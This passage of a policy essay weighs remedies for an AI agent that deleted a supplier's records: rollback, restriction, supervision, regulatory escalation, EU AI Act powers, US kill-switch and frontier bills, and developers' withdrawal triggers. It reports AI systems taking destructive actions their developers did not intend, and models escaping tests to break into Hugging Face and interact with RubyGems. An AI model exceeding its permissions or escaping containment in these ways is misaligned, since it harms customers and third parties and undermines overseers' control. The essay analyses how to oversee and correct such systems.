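Rollback ranks first and supervision last, but supervision's rank depends on a figure borrowed from large companies only for illustration. Nobody has shown that the figure applies to an AI agent. A supervisor who could block a deletion before it happened might prevent far more harms than the figure implies. Supervision would rank first if it prevented more than 75% of harms, and at 80% it would leave 0.8 harms a day.

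The other rankings are fragile too. If the earlier version turns out to have the same fault, rollback leaves four harms a day and drops to last place. The rankings also depend on how often the substitute causes harm. Restriction beats rollback if the substitute causes fewer than one harm per 150,000 tasks, and retirement beats both if it causes fewer than one per 212,500. If the substitute is a team of tired clerks who cause one harm per 40,000 tasks, retirement leaves five harms a day, which is worse than keeping the faulty agent.

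The severity of the harms can also change how the remedies rank. Suppose each harm costs $50,000 under either the earlier version or the substitute. The restriction blocks mass deletions, so the harms it lets through cost $5,000 each. Rollback then costs $50,000 a day and restriction $19,000, although restriction allows slightly more harms.

The gap between 1 and 1.1 harms a day is too small to decide between the remedies. Even if the developer could run both side by side at full volume, it would typically need more than two years of data to tell them apart with 95% confidence. It should treat them as equal and go to the fourth step, or combine them. If the restriction also prevented 80% of the earlier version's harms, the combination would leave 0.5 harms a day, 0.2 from the agent and 0.3 from the substitute.

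The table also leaves out time. Retraining might eventually produce a better agent than any of these, but if it takes six weeks and the old agent keeps running unchanged, customers will suffer 168 harms first. The developer should therefore choose an interim remedy tonight and take longer to choose a permanent one.

### When to escalate

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that regulators arrange their sanctions in a pyramid. The regulator uses persuasion at the base, where most cases should end. The levels above are warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and, at the top, its permanent loss. A regulator starts low, moves up if the company doesn't cooperate and comes back down if it does.

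One argument for starting with persuasion and escalating in steps is that persuasion is cheap and often enough. Another is that the steps make the regulator's threats credible. Companies know that a regulator whose only sanction is closure will hardly ever use it. Intermediate sanctions give the regulator a next step it would actually take, which Boeing's prosecutors lacked.

The pyramid suits the company better than the AI system. A company can take a warning as a reason to change, so the regulator can judge from its response whether to go further, but an agent learns nothing from a warning letter to its developer. If the developer tries the mildest restriction first and it fails, someone else loses their records. It is usually better to restrict the agent firmly at first and relax the restriction as evidence comes in, while the regulator starts gently with the company and gets tougher if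 necessary.

A regulator should skip the lower steps with a company if the next failure could do irreparable damage. It should also skip them if the company has concealed the harm or lied about it, because persuasion depends on honest answers. A company that has broken a similar promise has already had its chance at the lower step. And if the developer has lost control of copies of the system, talking to the developer won't reach the people running them.

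Skipping milder remedies has drawbacks. The US order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 started with one of the most severe remedies, and officials had published neither their evidence nor the conditions for lifting it. An emergency order is easier to accept if it expires within a few weeks unless the authority publishes its reasons.

### What the European Union can order

In the EU's AI Act, *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* (European Commission) set out a ladder of this kind for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

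| Article | What the Commission can do | What it could mean in the opening case |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information by a deadline | The developer hands over its test results and its account of the deletions |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do it, with access that can include source code | An outsider runs replay tests |
| 93 | Request compliance, measures to reduce a risk, or the model's restriction, withdrawal or recall | The developer limits the agent in the EU or takes it off the market |
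| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer pays if it refuses |

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" a measure, but Article 101 lets it fine a developer that refuses. The same maximum fine applies to a developer that gives misleading information or denies access to its model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% for those two failures, but the official text does not. Before fining a developer, the Commission must tell it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

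The steps can end without a sanction. During talks with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a developer whose model poses a systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce it. The Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to how companies can settle investigations under EU competition law. It also resembles a deferred prosecution agreement, so Jennings' objection to rewarding promises before results would apply here too. The commitments should at least include an exit test and name an outsider to run it.

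These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. He replied that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, citing the news agency AFP). He was describing what the law allows and did not announce a recall.

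Lawyers disagree about whether the powers cover a model that escapes during a test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's statement that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, called the Act "product legislation" built around placing things on the market, which makes it harder to apply to an unreleased model. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt in October. The logistics agent is already on sale, so its developer couldn't use this argument, but it might argue that deleting one supplier's orders is not a systemic risk to the whole EU. The Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern about such a risk.

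The process is also slow. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October, about three months after the companies disclosed their intrusions, and was still assessing their replies in early December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could open in December or January. The Act exempts research, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

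Staffing may explain some of the delay. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 people by 2030. The Commission also depends on developers to report their own incidents. Soares writes that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software.

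A recall might not achieve much by itself. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can say it has shut down one model and is using a different one. He thinks regulators should ask what would prevent the next incident, and suggests they could restrict a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem. This would let more of the model's useful work continue than a recall would.

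### What US authorities can order

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 93, but state attorneys general can sue a company under their consumer protection laws and ask a court to order it to stop a practice or repay customers. In California, the attorney general can also enforce SB-53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. A judge can make a court order very specific, but the case may take years, so suing is a poor way to stop deletions that are already under way.

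Members of Congress have proposed faster powers. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only in certain emergencies. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes the trigger as a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action its developer didn't intend. The power is meant for threats to human life or the economy, so the supplier's lost orders would probably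 not qualify.

The first requirement may be more useful than the second. An order to shut down a system does little if the developer can't carry it out, and a developer that can slow or suspend the system has milder options than shutting it down.

Three broader bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The first version of one of them, the FRONTIER Act, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). None of the three current texts would override stronger state laws.

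| Bill | Main difference from the others | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations would check models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Republican Jay Obernolte led the July version but has not formally joined Democrat Lori Trahan's revision |
| MONITOR Act | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Senator Adam Schiff has just introduced it |
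| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators would work inside companies and test models before internal use as well as release | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering the opening case. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as the supplier. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, but most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months to start, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The Secretary could therefore stop a model before the evaluators who might justify a milder remedy were in place.

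Congress has passed none of the four. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Slabe's proposed criminal offence is also only an idea so far.

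The White House has been quicker. Its task force on advanced AI has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's system of approvals would in effect formalise what the administration already does. But a later administration can easily drop an informal practice, as happened with corporate monitors.

### What developers have promised to do

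While the law is slow or unfinished, a developer's own safety framework could specify what would make the developer withdraw a model. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best existing practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap by copying what others already do.

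The wording about stopping is particularly weak. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and their frameworks did not make clear who made the final decision or who could veto it. Several judged risk relative to competitors, so they could lower their standards if a competitor did without breaking any promise. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors.

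Stelling and colleagues scored what the documents promised, not what the companies did, and a company may behave better than its framework requires. Their benchmark is also demanding for such a young industry, and because companies revise these documents, the scores describe them only as of late 2025. But under California's law, a company that has promised only to *consider* a pause is very hard to catch in a violation, so a developer takes on more legal risk by making a precise promise than a vague one. Legislators could correct this incentive by requiring every framework to contain a measurable trigger for withdrawal.

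Suppose the developer in the worked comparison restores the earlier version, which causes one harm a day on average, and promises to withdraw the agent's power to delete records on any day with five or more harms. If harms occur independently, this trigger would go off by chance about once every nine months. If the old fault returned, causing an average of four harms a day, the trigger would go off on 37% of days and catch the fault within three days about 75% of the time. A trigger of three harms would catch the fault on the first day 76% of the time, but it would also interrupt an agent working normally about every 12 days. The lower trigger is better for customers who can tolerate interruptions more easily than lost records.

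The developer can put this promise in its contracts with customers, who could then sue over a breach. It could also include the promise in its published framework, where California's law might apply, or offer it to the European Commission as a binding commitment if the case is serious enough. Wherever it makes the promise, the developer should name who counts the harms and who can restore the agent's power to delete, and neither should be the person responsible for selling the agent.
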